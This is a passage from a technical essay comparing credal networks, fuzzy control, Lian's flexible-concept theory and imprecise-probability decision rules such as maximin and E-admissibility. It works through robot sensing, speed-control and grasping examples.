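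When the usual sensor, with its rates of 0.8 and 0.1, then reports "open", the interval moves from [0.33, 0.75] to [0.80, 0.96]. A robot that starts with a vacuous belief can also learn. Because the door may have changed state, the robot's interval narrows from [0, 1] to [0.1, 0.9] by the next visit, and an "open" report then moves it to [0.47, 0.99]. If the door never changed state, the same report would leave the interval at [0, 1].

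Mauá and colleagues prove that strong independence and epistemic irrelevance give the same bounds for the latest hidden state, so engineers tracking a door or a gripper can use the fast algorithm under either definition. The bounds can differ for questions about the past. In one example, a later reading provides evidence about an earlier, missing one, and the lower probability is 0.57 under strong independence and 0.46 under epistemic irrelevance.

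To learn such a model from data, de Cooman and colleagues estimate how often each hidden transition occurred and use these counts in the imprecise Dirichlet model. They tested the approach on 200 Italian words, 63 of which contained errors like those a text scanner makes. The standard Viterbi algorithm returns the most probable original word, whereas their EstiHMM algorithm returns every word for which no other word is more probable under all the distributions in the set. For "OUANTO", Viterbi gave "DUANTO", while EstiHMM gave four candidates, including the correct "QUANTO".

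| | Words | Viterbi correct | EstiHMM includes correct word |
|---|---|---|---|
| EstiHMM returns one word | 155 | 134 (86%) | 134 (86%) |
| EstiHMM returns several | 45 | 23 (51%) | 38 (84%) |
| All words | 200 | 157 (78.5%) | 172 (86%) |

The overall comparison favours EstiHMM partly because a list has more chances to be right than a single word. The split between the first two rows is more useful because it shows that the program can identify cases where the precise answer is unreliable. A Bayesian program could also return several words when their probabilities are close, but the experiment did not include one. Cattaneo's criticism of comparisons that reward only the imprecise method for abstaining therefore applies here.

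### Use in practice

The applications in Mauá and Cozman's 2020 review are mostly classifiers and expert systems with simple structures. They include assessing the operational risk of banks, finding where debris flows may start in the Swiss mountains, and recognising human actions in video. None is a robotics application. Mauá and Cozman say that bounds are still hard to calculate for large networks.

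Antonucci's thesis describes the application closest to robotic sensing, a system for protecting no-fly areas. It combines reports from several sensors to judge an intruder's goal. On a television camera, gliders and business jets can look like light aircraft, but helicopters and balloons cannot. Even for a good observation, the model gives each such confusion a probability between 0 and 0.1, so the experts do not have to invent an exact error rate. GL2U then calculates the bounds.

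Engineers can also keep a precise network and use a credal one to check its decisions. Mauá and Cozman describe a method by Jasper De Bock and colleagues that tests whether the most probable answer would stay the same if the tables changed by a given amount. The test takes about as much computation as ordinary Bayesian inference. For the stalled robot, the midpoint probability of 0.35 makes a sound battery the more probable diagnosis. But the upper bound is 0.57, so the diagnosis could change even if all five numbers stay within their intervals.

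## Fuzzy rules and Lian's theory of flexible concepts

Credal networks need numerical bounds, but people tend to instruct robots with words such as "near" and "slow". Fuzzy set theory, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, represents such a word by a membership function. Lian's theory of flexible concepts uses similar functions but draws conclusions from them differently, so the two theories could give a robot different commands for the same sensor reading.

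### Membership functions

An ordinary set either contains a distance or excludes it, while a fuzzy set's membership function assigns the distance a degree of membership between 0 and 1. *Theory of Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1977) describes the theory as an attempt to develop concepts and techniques for dealing with such cases systematically.

Suppose a robot's designers decide that "near" fits fully up to 1 metre and not at all from 3 metres. If the degree falls in a straight line between those points, a distance of x metres has the degree

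near(x) = (3 − x) / 2, for x between 1 and 3

An obstacle at 2 metres then counts as "near" with degree 0.5, and one at 2.4 metres with degree 0.3. The core of the set, where the degree is 1, runs from 0 to 1 metre. The support, where the degree is above 0, extends to 3 metres.

Zadeh's basic operations use only the degrees. The degree of "not near" is 1 minus the degree of "near", "and" takes the smaller of two degrees, and "or" takes the larger. If the obstacle is near to degree 0.3 and the floor is slippery to degree 0.8, "near and slippery" has degree 0.3.

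A function for "near" that suits a cup and a door will not suit an airport and a city. Pang, Martínez and colleagues write in *Hierarchical structure analysis of linguistic expressions using concept lattice* that working out how expressions relate to each other in different contexts remains a challenge. They start from interval type-2 fuzzy sets, which give each value a range of degrees, so 2.4 metres might count as "near" to a degree between 0.2 and 0.4.

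### Why a degree is not a probability

A floor that is slightly damp everywhere is "wet" to degree 0.1, which is different from having a 10% probability of being flooded. A robot that crosses the damp floor gets slightly damp wheels every time, while a robot that crosses the floor that might be flooded has a one in ten chance of ruining its motors. If someone inspects both floors first, the probability of a flood becomes 0 or 1, but the damp floor is still wet to degree 0.1.

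Degrees also combine differently from probabilities. At 2 metres, "near" and "not near" both have degree 0.5, so "near and not near" also has degree 0.5 under Zadeh's operations, whereas the probability that a statement and its negation are both true is always 0. The degrees of "near" and "slippery" are enough to calculate the degree of "near and slippery", but the probabilities of two statements alone give only bounds on the probability that both are true.

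A degree can nevertheless come from a probability. If each speaker has a personal cut-off for "near", and 30% of speakers would still use the word at 2.4 metres, the designers can set the degree to 0.3. This is the probability of the word given the distance, so they can use it as a likelihood in Bayes' rule. Because the cut-off varies between speakers, "near" is a random set. *How to Fully Represent Expert Information about Imprecise Properties*, by Nguyen and Kreinovich, surveys random sets alongside fuzzy sets as ways to store experts' imprecise words in a computer.

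For example, a robot believes a cup is equally likely to be at any distance up to 6 metres from a door, and a person says it is near the door. The robot multiplies its even prior by the membership function for "near" and rescales the result. This raises the probability that the cup is within 1 metre from 0.17 to 0.50, and within 2 metres from 0.33 to 0.88. The calculation assumes that people say "near" whenever the word fits. A speaker who sees the cup 10 cm from the door may prefer "right next to", in which case "near" is evidence against the shortest distances.

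Philosophers disagree about what graded words mean. In *模糊语词的概率解释* ("A Probabilistic Interpretation of Vague Words"), 邢 (2026) argues that each leading theory, including the one based on degrees of truth, has its own problems. 邢 proposes combining many-valued logic with probability, and argues that the combination matches ordinary usage and suits current AI applications.

### A controller with two rules

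A fuzzy controller turns measurements into commands using rules written in words. Ebrahim Mamdani and Sedrak Assilian built an early one for a small steam engine in the 1970s. A speed controller for the robot might have two rules:

- If the obstacle is near, drive slowly.
- If the obstacle is far, drive fast.

Let "far" mean "not near", and let the rules recommend 0.2 and 1.0 metres per second. The sensor now measures 2.4 metres.

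1. Fuzzification converts the measurement into degrees, 0.3 for "near" and 0.7 for "far".
2. Each rule fires to the degree of its condition, so "drive slowly" gets a weight of 0.3 and "drive fast" a weight of 0.7.
3. The program averages the recommended speeds with those weights, which gives 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.76 metres per second.

This is the simplest form of a method named after Michio Sugeno. In Mamdani's method, "slow" and "fast" are themselves fuzzy sets of speeds. The program caps each set at the degree to which its rule applies, overlays the capped shapes and takes the centre of their combined area. This last step, which turns the combined shape into one number, is called defuzzification.

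Because the program takes a weighted average, it needs the second rule. If it contained only "if near, drive slowly", it would divide 0.3 × 0.2 by a total weight of 0.3 and return 0.2 metres per second. The robot would then drive at the same speed whether the rule barely applied or fully applied.

The two-rule controller is easy to check. Between 1 and 3 metres it calculates the straight line

speed = 0.4 × distance − 0.2

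and outside that range the speed is constant. An engineer could have programmed this line directly. Fuzzy rules are more useful with several inputs, when experienced operators can describe what to do but nobody has a formula.

SRI International's mobile robot Flakey used fuzzy rules to blend behaviours such as avoiding obstacles and heading for a goal. It finished second in the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's first robot competition in 1992. This shows that fuzzy control could run a capable robot, but it is weak evidence for fuzzy rules in particular, because the result also depended on the robots' sensors and planning. The winner, the University of Michigan's CARMEL, also used a different method to avoid obstacles.

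### Zadeh's compositional rule of inference

The controller started from an exact distance. Zadeh's compositional rule also accepts a fact in words, such as "the obstacle is about 2.4 metres away". It represents the rule "if A, then B" as a fuzzy relation R, which gives a degree to every pair of a distance x and a speed y. If A′ is the fact, the conclusion B′ gives each speed the degree

B′(y) = the largest value, over all x, of min(A′(x), R(x, y))

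In controllers, R(x, y) is usually min(A(x), B(y)). An exact reading of 2.4 metres then caps "slow" at 0.3, as in Mamdani's method. If the fact is instead "about 2.4 metres", with a degree of 1 at 2.4 that fades to zero at 2.0 and 2.8, it overlaps most with "near" at about 2.17 metres, where both have a degree of 0.42. The cap on "slow" rises to 0.42 because the vaguer fact allows shorter distances, which fit "near" better.

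Lian argues against a different relation, also Zadeh's, which treats the rule as a logical implication:

R(x, y) = max(1 − A(x), min(A(x), B(y)))

This relation allows any speed to the extent that the obstacle is not near. At 2.4 metres it gives every speed a degree of 0.7, so the robot cannot use it to choose how fast to drive.

Lian's most serious objection is that the compositional rule conflicts with modus ponens, the principle that "if A, then B" and "A" together imply "B". The objection is correct for this relation. If the fact is "the obstacle is near", which is exactly the rule's condition, the conclusion should be "slow". But at 2 metres, A(x) and 1 − A(x) are both 0.5, so every speed gets a degree of at least 0.5, even one that is not slow at all, and the conclusion is max(0.5, slow).

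The relation that controllers use does not have this fault. With min(A(x), B(y)), the fact "near" returns exactly "slow". Some implications also pass the test if the designer pairs them with a suitable "and". For example, Jan Łukasiewicz's implication, min(1, 1 − a + b), passes with max(0, a + b − 1) as the "and". Lian counts more than ten implication operators and more than ten ways to compose relations, and finds the variety suspicious. The variety does mean a designer has to justify the choice, but a fault in one operator does not extend to all of them.

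### Computing with words

In *From Computing with Numbers to Computing with Words*, Zadeh (1999) later proposed a wider programme for computing with words and statements from ordinary language, such as "Berkeley is near San Francisco" and "the price of gas is low and declining". The method translates each statement into a constraint on some quantity, calculates with the constraints and translates the result back into words.

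The statements "the cup is near the door" and "the door is about 4 metres from the desk" together limit how far the cup can be from the desk. In this example, "about 4 metres" fits fully at 4 metres, and the fit falls steadily to zero at 3.5 and 4.5 metres. At full degree, the cup is within 1 metre of the door and the door is exactly 4 metres from the desk, so the cup is between 3 and 5 metres from the desk. At degree 0.5, the cup is within 2 metres of the door and the door is 3.75 to 4.25 metres from the desk, so the cup is between 1.75 and 6.25 metres from the desk. The outermost limits are 0.5 and 7.5 metres.

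The result is a fuzzy set of distances, much wider than the set for either statement. To report it, the program has to find a phrase with a similar membership function, perhaps "a few metres away". Long chains of such statements soon become uninformative, for the same reason that interval calculations do.

### Lian's account of graded words

Lian began to doubt the compositional rule in the early 1990s while building expert systems, programs that apply rules obtained from human specialists. The resulting theory begins with the origin of words such as "tall". Magnitudes such as height, temperature and age vary continuously, so each value closely resembles its neighbours. A chain of similar heights therefore connects a very short person to a very tall one without a natural break. Lian calls this "uniform chain similarity".

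People cannot remember or communicate every number on such a scale. According to Lian, the brain therefore groups neighbouring values loosely, which he calls flexible clustering, and uses one word for each group. Adult heights from 1.40 to 2.50 metres become "short", "average" and "tall", with a gradual transition from one group to the next. In *Flexible Concepts and Flexible Linguistic Values and Their Mathematical Models*, Lian (2016) derives formulas for such groups, starting from a general interval of numbers.

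Lian concluded that fuzzy sets are too general for this purpose. A fuzzy set's membership function may have any shape, so 2 metres could count as near, 3 metres as not near and 4 metres as near again. Grouping neighbouring values rules this out. Lian's account works best for words that describe one measurable quantity. His examples also include "friendly" and "beautiful", and a designer would have to decide which measurements these words depend on before clustering the values.

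*Modeling of Flexible Concepts* (Lian, 2016) discusses how to obtain the functions for a known concept and how those functions change. The designer still has to choose where the core and the support end, as with a fuzzy set.

### Truth-degrees above 1

Lian gives each concept a consistency function as well as a membership function. The membership function describes the degree to which a value belongs to the concept, and the consistency function describes how strongly the value has the property. In the simplest case, the consistency function is the sloping line of the membership function, continued above 1 and below 0. For "near" it is (3 − x) / 2, so an obstacle at 0.5 metres has a degree of 1.25 and one at 4 metres has −0.5. The largest degree, which Lian writes as β, is 1.5 in this example and occurs when the obstacle touches the robot.

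These values can serve as the truth-degrees of statements such as "the obstacle is near". In most many-valued logics, the highest truth-degree is 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* notes that truth-degrees have no standard interpretation, but that logicians usually let 0 and 1 act like "false" and "true", or even "absolutely false" and "absolutely true". On that reading, a statement cannot be 25% more than true. Lian's figure makes more sense as a measure of the margin by which the distance meets the standard for "near". It also preserves information that the membership function loses by giving 1 to both 0.5 metres and 1 metre.

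### Near-true inference

Lian calls inference "near-true" if it uses only statements with a truth-degree above 0.5, and "degree-true" if any degree above 0 is enough. Ordinary fuzzy reasoning is roughly degree-true. The values whose degree exceeds 0.5 form the concept's extended core, which for "near" is every distance below 2 metres. This set is already known in fuzzy set theory as the strong 0.5-cut, so Lian's innovation is mainly to base inference on it.

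The 0.5 threshold has a logical advantage when "if A, then B" is read as "not A, or B", with degree max(1 − a, b), where a and b are the degrees of A and B. If both "A" and "if A, then B" have a degree above 0.5, then 1 − a is below 0.5, so b must exceed 0.5. Modus ponens therefore always leads from near-true premises to a near-true conclusion. This fails with a threshold of 0. If a is 0.5 and b is 0, both premises have a degree of 0.5, but the conclusion is completely false.

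The philosopher Nicholas Smith separately reached a similar threshold in his fuzzy account of vagueness, on which an argument is valid if premises above 0.5 guarantee a conclusion of at least 0.5. *Tolerance and Degrees of Truth*, by Cobreros, Égré and colleagues, compares that account with their own "strict-tolerant" logic, which holds premises to a stricter standard than conclusions. Both are theories of valid argument and were not designed for control tasks such as setting a robot's speed.

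### One obstacle, two kinds of inference

At 2.4 metres, "near" has a degree of 0.3. The fuzzy rule "if near, drive slowly" fires weakly and lowers the speed from 1.0 to 0.76 metres per second. Under near-true inference the rule does not fire, and only "if far, drive fast" applies, with a degree of 0.7.

The robot's speed then depends on how the designer turns "fast" into a number. The simplest way is to assign each word a fixed speed. Lian also attaches numerical functions, called adjoint functions, to rules. Such a function could give the conclusion the same degree as the condition. If "slow" applies fully up to 0.2 metres per second and falls linearly to zero at 1.0, and "fast" is its opposite, then the speed that is fast to degree 0.7 is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.76 metres per second, the same as the fuzzy result.

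| Distance | Degree of "near" | Fuzzy controller | Near-true, fixed speeds | Near-true, same degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 1 (Lian: 1.25) | 0.20 m/s | 0.20 m/s | 0.00 m/s |
| 1.9 m | 0.55 | 0.56 m/s | 0.20 m/s | 0.56 m/s |
| 2.1 m | 0.45 | 0.64 m/s | 1.00 m/s | 0.64 m/s |
| 2.4 m | 0.30 | 0.76 m/s | 1.00 m/s | 0.76 m/s |
| 4.0 m | 0 (Lian: −0.5) | 1.00 m/s | 1.00 m/s | 1.40 m/s |

When each rule sets a fixed speed, near-true inference brings back the sharp boundary that graded words were meant to avoid. If an obstacle moves from 1.9 to 2.1 metres away, the robot speeds up fivefold, and at exactly 2 metres neither rule fires. Around that distance, a sensor error of a few centimetres could make the robot lurch repeatedly.

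The last column has no such jump. It differs from the fuzzy controller only at the ends, where degrees above 1 continue the straight line. At 0.5 metres this is an improvement, since the robot stops. At 4 metres the speed may be higher than is safe for the robot, so the designer has to add a limit. The designer of a fuzzy controller could get a similar stop by adding a rule for "very near".

Near-true inference also depends on a well-chosen vocabulary. If "far" began only at 2.5 metres and reached degree 1 at 4.5 metres, an obstacle at 2.6 metres would be near to degree 0.2 and far to degree 0.05. No rule would fire under near-true inference, while the fuzzy controller would average the two rules' speeds and drive at 0.36 metres per second. Lian's complementary partitions, in which the degrees of neighbouring words add up to 1, avoid such gaps.

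### Probabilities of flexible events

In 1968, Zadeh proposed calculating the probability of an event such as "the next obstacle will be near" by averaging the membership function of "near" over the possible distances. If the obstacle is equally likely to be at any distance up to 5 metres, this average is 0.4. Lian also treats such events, and adds a "practical probability" that counts only the extended core. Here the extended core is the distances below 2 metres, so the practical probability is also 0.4.

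The two figures agree here because the distribution is even and covers the whole slope. But if obstacles in a corridor are always between 2 and 3 metres away, the average degree of "near" is 0.25, while the practical probability is 0. The practical probability is more useful for a robot that uses near-true inference, because it predicts how often the rule will fire. Both calculations need an exact probability distribution, so neither works when the distribution is known only within bounds.

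### Are Lian's methods better?

Lian claims advantages in logic, efficiency and accuracy. The paper uses definitions and diagrams to argue for them, and refers to "example tests" in the book.

The result about modus ponens follows from the definitions, but the claim that near-true inference matches the way the human brain works does not. Psychologists could test that claim by asking people what they conclude from a rule whose condition is met only to degree 0.4. If people slow down a little for an obstacle that is only somewhat near, they behave more like the fuzzy controller.

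Another of Lian's logical objections is that a fuzzy rule ignores whether a reading is above or below the rule's central value. Suppose a rule reads "if the obstacle is about 2 metres away, drive at about 0.5 metres per second", and the degree of fit to "about 2 metres" falls to zero at 1 and 3 metres. Readings of 1.8 and 2.2 metres both fit to degree 0.8, so a fuzzy program with only this rule gives the same speed for both. Lian is right about a single rule, but neighbouring rules restore the distinction. If similar rules recommend 0.2 metres per second at about 1 metre and 0.8 at about 3 metres, the weighted average speed is 0.44 metres per second for the 1.8-metre reading and 0.56 for the 2.2-metre reading.

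Fuzzy researchers can also dispute that their logic lacks foundations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that all the main types of logical calculus exist for many-valued systems, though some only for systems with finitely many values. Those foundations do not validate any particular controller, and Mamdani's method is better understood as interpolation between rules than as deduction. Lian makes the same point about interpolation, but adds that the principle behind fuzzy systems that can approximate any function "can not be clearly explained". The two-rule controller is easy to explain, though, because a weighted average of two speeds gives a straight line.

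The definitions do imply that fewer rules fire, which could save computation. With four sensors and two overlapping words for each reading, up to 2⁴ = 16 fuzzy rules may fire, whereas near-true inference with complementary words uses at most one. But the program still has to find that rule, and a modern processor can evaluate 16 short rules very quickly. Only a timing test on a robot's own hardware could show whether the saving matters.

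The accuracy argument is weaker. Lian argues that near-true inference gives better results than degree-true inference because its truth-degrees span a narrower range, from 0.5 to β rather than from 0 to β. But a truth-degree measures how well a word fits, not how close the command is to the right one. If the right speed follows the straight line, the fuzzy controller has no error between 1 and 3 metres, while near-true inference with fixed speeds is wrong by up to 0.4 metres per second.

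Lian makes a related argument from area. The supports of "near" and "slow" cover distances up to 3 metres and speeds up to 1.0 metre per second. Their extended cores cover distances up to 2 metres and speeds up to 0.6 metres per second, which is 40% of the area. Lian infers that errors in the smaller region cannot, on the whole, be larger than those in the larger one. That comparison would be fair if each method picked an arbitrary point in its region, but a fuzzy controller calculates a specific one.

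Lian's best practical point is that defuzzification by weighted average can produce an action that barely fits any of the rules. For example, a robot may have one rule to steer 30° left if an obstacle is to the right, and another to steer 30° right if it is to the left. An obstacle almost straight ahead might count as "right" to degree 0.55 and "left" to degree 0.45. The weighted average is then 0.55 × 30 − 0.45 × 30 = 3° left, so the robot drives into the obstacle. If the degree to which a steering angle counts as "left" rises linearly from 0 at 0° to 1 at 30°, an angle of 3° counts as "left" only to degree 0.1.

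Near-true inference uses only the stronger rule. Carrying over the degree of 0.55 gives 16.5° left, which is inside the extended core of "left", as Lian says his conversion always guarantees. That guarantee prevents a real fault here. Designers of fuzzy systems also know the problem, and can use the strongest rule's command instead of the average. Both remedies need some protection against noise, which may otherwise make the robot switch between left and right as it approaches. Averaging therefore suits a speed that should change smoothly, while selecting one rule suits a choice between two ways round an obstacle.

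Lian also suspects that outputs outside the extended core are an important reason fuzzy control is "not reliable and stable enough". But control theorists can prove that many Sugeno-type controllers are stable, given a model of the machine. Running both kinds of inference on one robot, with the same membership functions and sensor noise, would allow a fair comparison of collisions, travel times and sudden changes of speed.

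### Reception and evidence

No one appears to have published a robot experiment with Lian's system or an independent benchmark of it against fuzzy control, although researchers could have used parts of the system under other names. The 2016 book contains its own examples of flexible control and pattern recognition. Lian also writes in the paper that preliminary study shows the system could in theory provide an alternative form of deep learning, but gives no results.

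Witold Pedrycz, a prominent researcher in fuzzy systems, reviewed Lian's book for the mathematical database zbMATH in 2017. In the published extract, he writes that it "could be of interest to various groups of readers" and calls it "yet another avenue" for representing and processing imprecise information. These remarks are polite but fall well short of endorsing Lian's claim to surpass fuzzy methods. A bookseller's page for the second edition quotes only this review of the first edition.

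Lian accepts that the system can also be viewed as an "amendment" to fuzzy technology, which seems the fairest description. Cores, supports and cuts at 0.5 are standard in fuzzy set theory, and in the speed example Lian's method gave the same result as the fuzzy method wherever the degrees lay between 0 and 1, except at exactly 0.5.

### Graded words in language models

In the 2024 second edition, Lian proposes combining the theory with large language models to help them understand and generate graded words. The publisher's description presents the theory and the models as complementary but reports no test, and none of the listed chapter titles mentions language models.

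Large language models already plan tasks for robots, and *Large language model-based task planning for service robots* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research. A language model handles "put the cup near the door" without anyone writing a membership function for "near". It learned how people use the word from a huge number of sentences, including that "near" covers longer distances for airports than for cups. Fuzzy systems and systems based on Lian's theory both need a designer to supply this knowledge.

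Designers can estimate a membership function by repeatedly asking a language model whether a cup at a given distance from a door is near it, then varying the distance. The share of "yes" answers at each distance forms a curve. Like the survey of speakers, this curve gives the probability of a word for a known distance, so a robot could use it as a likelihood in Bayes' rule. The answers may change with the wording of the question, and they reflect usage in the training text, which may differ from usage among the people in one building.

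In 2024, Catarina Belém and colleagues asked language models what probability a speaker had in mind when using phrases such as "probably" and "unlikely". Seven of ten models gave answers similar to people's, but the models' answers depended more than people's did on whether the statement was true. A robot with that bias would misread a speaker who was sincerely mistaken. Today's models are much stronger, so the size of the effect may have changed.

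One way to carry out Lian's proposal would be to ask the language model for only two distances, the farthest that is certainly "near" and the closest that certainly is not. A conventional program could then build the function, show it to the user for correction and apply it the same way each time. The language model would supply the context, and engineers could inspect the numbers that control the motors. This design does not require near-true inference, and a fuzzy controller could use the same two distances.

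## Choosing an action when the probabilities disagree

A fuzzy controller always produces a command, because it averages its rules or applies the strongest. A credal set may leave the choice open, because the best action can differ from one distribution in the set to another. Researchers have proposed several decision rules for such cases, and these can lead to different choices even for a single grasp.

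### Three grasps and four rules

Suppose a robot has to pick up an object that is either rigid or soft. The probability that it is rigid, p, lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Grasp A works only on a rigid object and grasp B only on a soft one. Grasp C, a loose scoop, works 45% of the time on either.

| Grasp | Probability of success | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | p | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| B | 1 − p | 0.30 | 0.70 |
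| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, give algorithms for these four rules, among others:

- Maximin chooses the action whose lowest expected value is highest. The robot uses C.
- Interval dominance drops an action if its highest expected value is below another action's lowest. All three grasps remain.
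- Maximality drops an action if some other action is better under every distribution. All three remain again, because A beats C only when p is above 0.45, and B beats C only when p is below 0.55.
- E-admissibility keeps an action only if it is best, or tied for best, under at least one distribution. A and B remain, but C does not, because the better of A and B always succeeds with probability 0.5 or more.

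Maximin selects C because it guarantees a 45% chance of success, while A or B alone might succeed only 30% of the time. E-admissibility rules C out because nobody who settled on a single value of p, whatever the value, would choose it.

Interval dominance is the most permissive of the four because it compares only the ends of the intervals. Suppose grasp D is the same as A but with a worn finger pad, so it works on 90% of rigid objects. Its probability of success runs from 0.27 to 0.63. The upper end exceeds C's 0.45, so interval dominance keeps D. Maximality drops it because A is better than D for every value of p.

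The rules also require different amounts of computation. With n actions, Kikuti and colleagues solve n optimisation problems for maximin or E-admissibility, 2n − 1 for interval dominance and up to n² − n for maximality. For 100 candidate grasps, that is 100 problems for maximin or E-admissibility, 199 for interval dominance and up to 9,900 for maximality. E-admissibility had a reputation for being the hardest to compute because it compares each action with all the others at once.

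If the robot tosses a fair coin and uses A on heads and B on tails, it succeeds with probability p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 0.5, whatever p is. This beats C under every distribution, so all four rules exclude C once the coin toss is an option. The calculation assumes that the toss is independent of the object.

### What to do with a tie

E-admissibility leaves the robot with A and B and no reason to prefer either. Jon Williamson, who defends precise probabilities, objects that such ties lead to paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that one reason for using sets of probabilities was to represent options as incomparable. That answers the philosophical objection, but the robot must still either move its arm or keep it still. Keeping it still is also an action with drawbacks, so the designer should include it among the options to which the rule is applied.

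A second criterion can break some ties. In Isaac Levi's theory, the chooser first keeps the E-admissible actions and then applies further conditions that depend on what the chooser values. If a failed A would crush a soft object but a failed B would only let a rigid one slip, a designer could include the damage in the payoffs and use maximin as the second criterion. The robot would then choose B. If the payoffs are equal, A and B have the same lowest value and the tie remains.

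The robot can also gather information before it acts. Suppose a light squeeze correctly identifies both rigid and soft objects 90% of the time. If the robot uses A after a "firm" reading and B after a "soft" one, it succeeds with probability 0.9 for every value of p. If there is no time to squeeze, tossing a coin to choose between A and B is better than always using the same one. A robot that always uses A may succeed on only 30% of a long series of objects, whereas a fresh toss for each object keeps the long-run success rate at about 50%.

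### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga argues that none of these rules is acceptable for a perfectly rational agent. In his example from *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010), someone offers you two bets, A and then B, on a claim H, such as "it will rain tomorrow". You know in advance that you will be offered B immediately after you decide on A, and that you will learn nothing about H in between. You care only about money, and your probability for H is the interval [0.1, 0.8].

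| Bets accepted | If H is true | If H is false | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | −$10 | $15 | −$5 to $12.50 |
| B only | $15 | −$10 | −$7.50 to $10 |
| Both | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Refusing both bets means giving up a certain $5. Someone with a precise probability never refuses both, because A is worth taking when the probability of H is below 0.6 and B when it is above 0.4, and every probability satisfies at least one of these conditions. With the interval, each bet gains money on average under some probabilities and loses it under others, so a permissive rule such as E-admissibility seems to allow refusing A and then B.

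Elga considers several ways to prevent this and rejects them all. One is to bet according to the middle of your interval, 0.45. But evidence too vague to justify a probability of exactly 0.45 is also too vague to make a $100 ticket on H worth exactly $45. Another is to narrow your interval to [0.6, 0.8] once you refuse A, so that you would then accept B. By the same rule, putting on a raincoat would make you more confident of rain, although your choice of coat is no evidence about the weather.

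You could also plan to accept B if you refuse A, and then keep to the plan. Elga objects using the example of Sally, who cares only about money and is deciding whether to accept bet B. In one situation she has already refused A, and in another nobody has offered it to her. Accepting B would have the same monetary consequences in both, so rationality cannot require her to accept it in only one of them. Elga concludes that perfect rationality requires precise probabilities.

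### The replies

Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich replied that a maximin chooser who thinks ahead accepts both bets. Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, explains the reasoning, which works backwards from the second bet:

1. If you have accepted A, accepting B guarantees $5, while refusing it leaves you with A alone, whose lowest expected value is −$5. You would accept B.
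2. If you have refused A, accepting B has a lowest expected value of −$7.50, while refusing it is worth $0. You would refuse B.
3. The decision about A is therefore a choice between $5 and $0, so you accept A.

A maximin chooser who considers each bet in isolation refuses both. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga conceded that the original criticism does not apply to maximin, but added that maximin sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

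In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler proves that maximin rules out refusing both bets if you know your own beliefs, are certain that you will choose rationally later, and expect to remember your first choice. Under the same conditions, E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance allow you to refuse both. Suppose you think you are equally likely to accept or refuse B later, whether or not you accept A. Under a distribution that makes H certain, refusing A is worth $7.50 on average and accepting it is worth −$2.50, so refusing A is E-admissible. Chandler's printed calculation uses the distribution that makes H false, under which accepting A is better, but the result holds. Refusing B afterwards is also E-admissible, under a distribution that makes H improbable.

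Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, defend the permissive rules. They argue that a rule is unacceptable if it obliges you to take a sure loss, but can be reasonable if it only permits one. They also object that Elga's argument seems too strong, because it would count equally against treating any two goods, such as a career and a friendship, as incomparable.

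Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, objects to the backward reasoning. People with imprecise probabilities often decide on a whim or by tossing a coin, and might decide differently five minutes later with the same evidence, so when they decide about A they cannot predict what they will do about B. This is a good objection to maximin as an account of people. It has less force for a robot, which can compute its later choice by running its decision rule in advance, if the rule does not break ties at random.

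Sarah Moss, Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud have proposed newer rules that avoid refusing both bets and are less cautious than maximin. Bradley shows that all three have difficulty allowing the usual choices in the Ellsberg urn when the bets come one after the other on separate draws. Maximin allows those choices, but Bradley considers it too precise because it ranks every pair of options and so does not allow suspended judgement.

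For an engineer, it is still a defect that the program may lose $5. A simple repair is to apply E-admissibility to complete plans instead of single bets. "A only" is best when the probability of H is at most 0.4, "both" when it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and "B only" when it is at least 0.6. "Neither" is never best, so the program rejects it. This repair works only if the robot carries out its chosen plan.

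### How a robot abandons its own plan

The coin toss between grasps shows why a maximin robot may fail to do so. Before the toss, the robot compares plans that specify a grasp for each result:

| Grasp on heads | Grasp on tails | Probability of success | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| C | C | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| A | C | p/2 + 0.225 | 0.375 |
| A | A | p | 0.30 |

The best plan is A on heads and B on tails. If the coin lands heads, the robot updates every distribution in its set by Bayes' rule, but the coin carries no information about the object, so p is still between 0.3 and 0.7. The lowest probability of success is now 0.3 for grasp A and 0.45 for C, so if the robot applies maximin again, it switches to C. If the coin had landed tails, it would have switched from B to C for the same reason. Either way, the robot gives up a plan with a 50% chance of success for one with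 a 45% chance.

The reversal happens because the robot changes which distribution it treats as the worst case. When it plans, it evaluates both branches with the same distribution, and any value of p that is bad for A is good for B. After heads it uses p = 0.3, and after tails it would have used p = 0.7, but no single distribution makes the plan bad in both branches. Economists call this conflict between a plan and later choices dynamic inconsistency.

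Kikuti and colleagues describe an example by Teddy Seidenfeld with the same structure, in which a probability lies between 0.25 and 0.75. They also show that interval dominance can accept a plan and then, at a later step, reject an action the plan requires. They believe they are the first to point this out. E-admissibility and maximality never do this. For example, both still allow A after heads. But maximality also allows C after either result, so a robot that forgets its plan could end up choosing C every time.

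### When free information looks harmful

I. J. Good's theorem on free information is roughly that looking before you act never lowers your expected result if you have a precise probability, because you can always ignore what you see. If p is exactly 0.6, for example, the robot uses A whether or not it sees a coin, and succeeds 60% of the time.

The theorem fails under maximin. Suppose a switch in the gripper tosses the coin internally and applies A or B without showing the result. A robot that uses the switch blindly succeeds with probability 0.5. It could instead read the result first, at no cost, and then choose any grasp. Reading the result dilates the probability that the switch's choice will work from exactly 0.5 to [0.3, 0.7]. Under maximin, the robot compares the lower end of that interval, 0.3, with C's 0.45 and chooses C. If a successful grasp is worth €100, a robot that can predict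 this choice should pay up to €5 to keep the result hidden.

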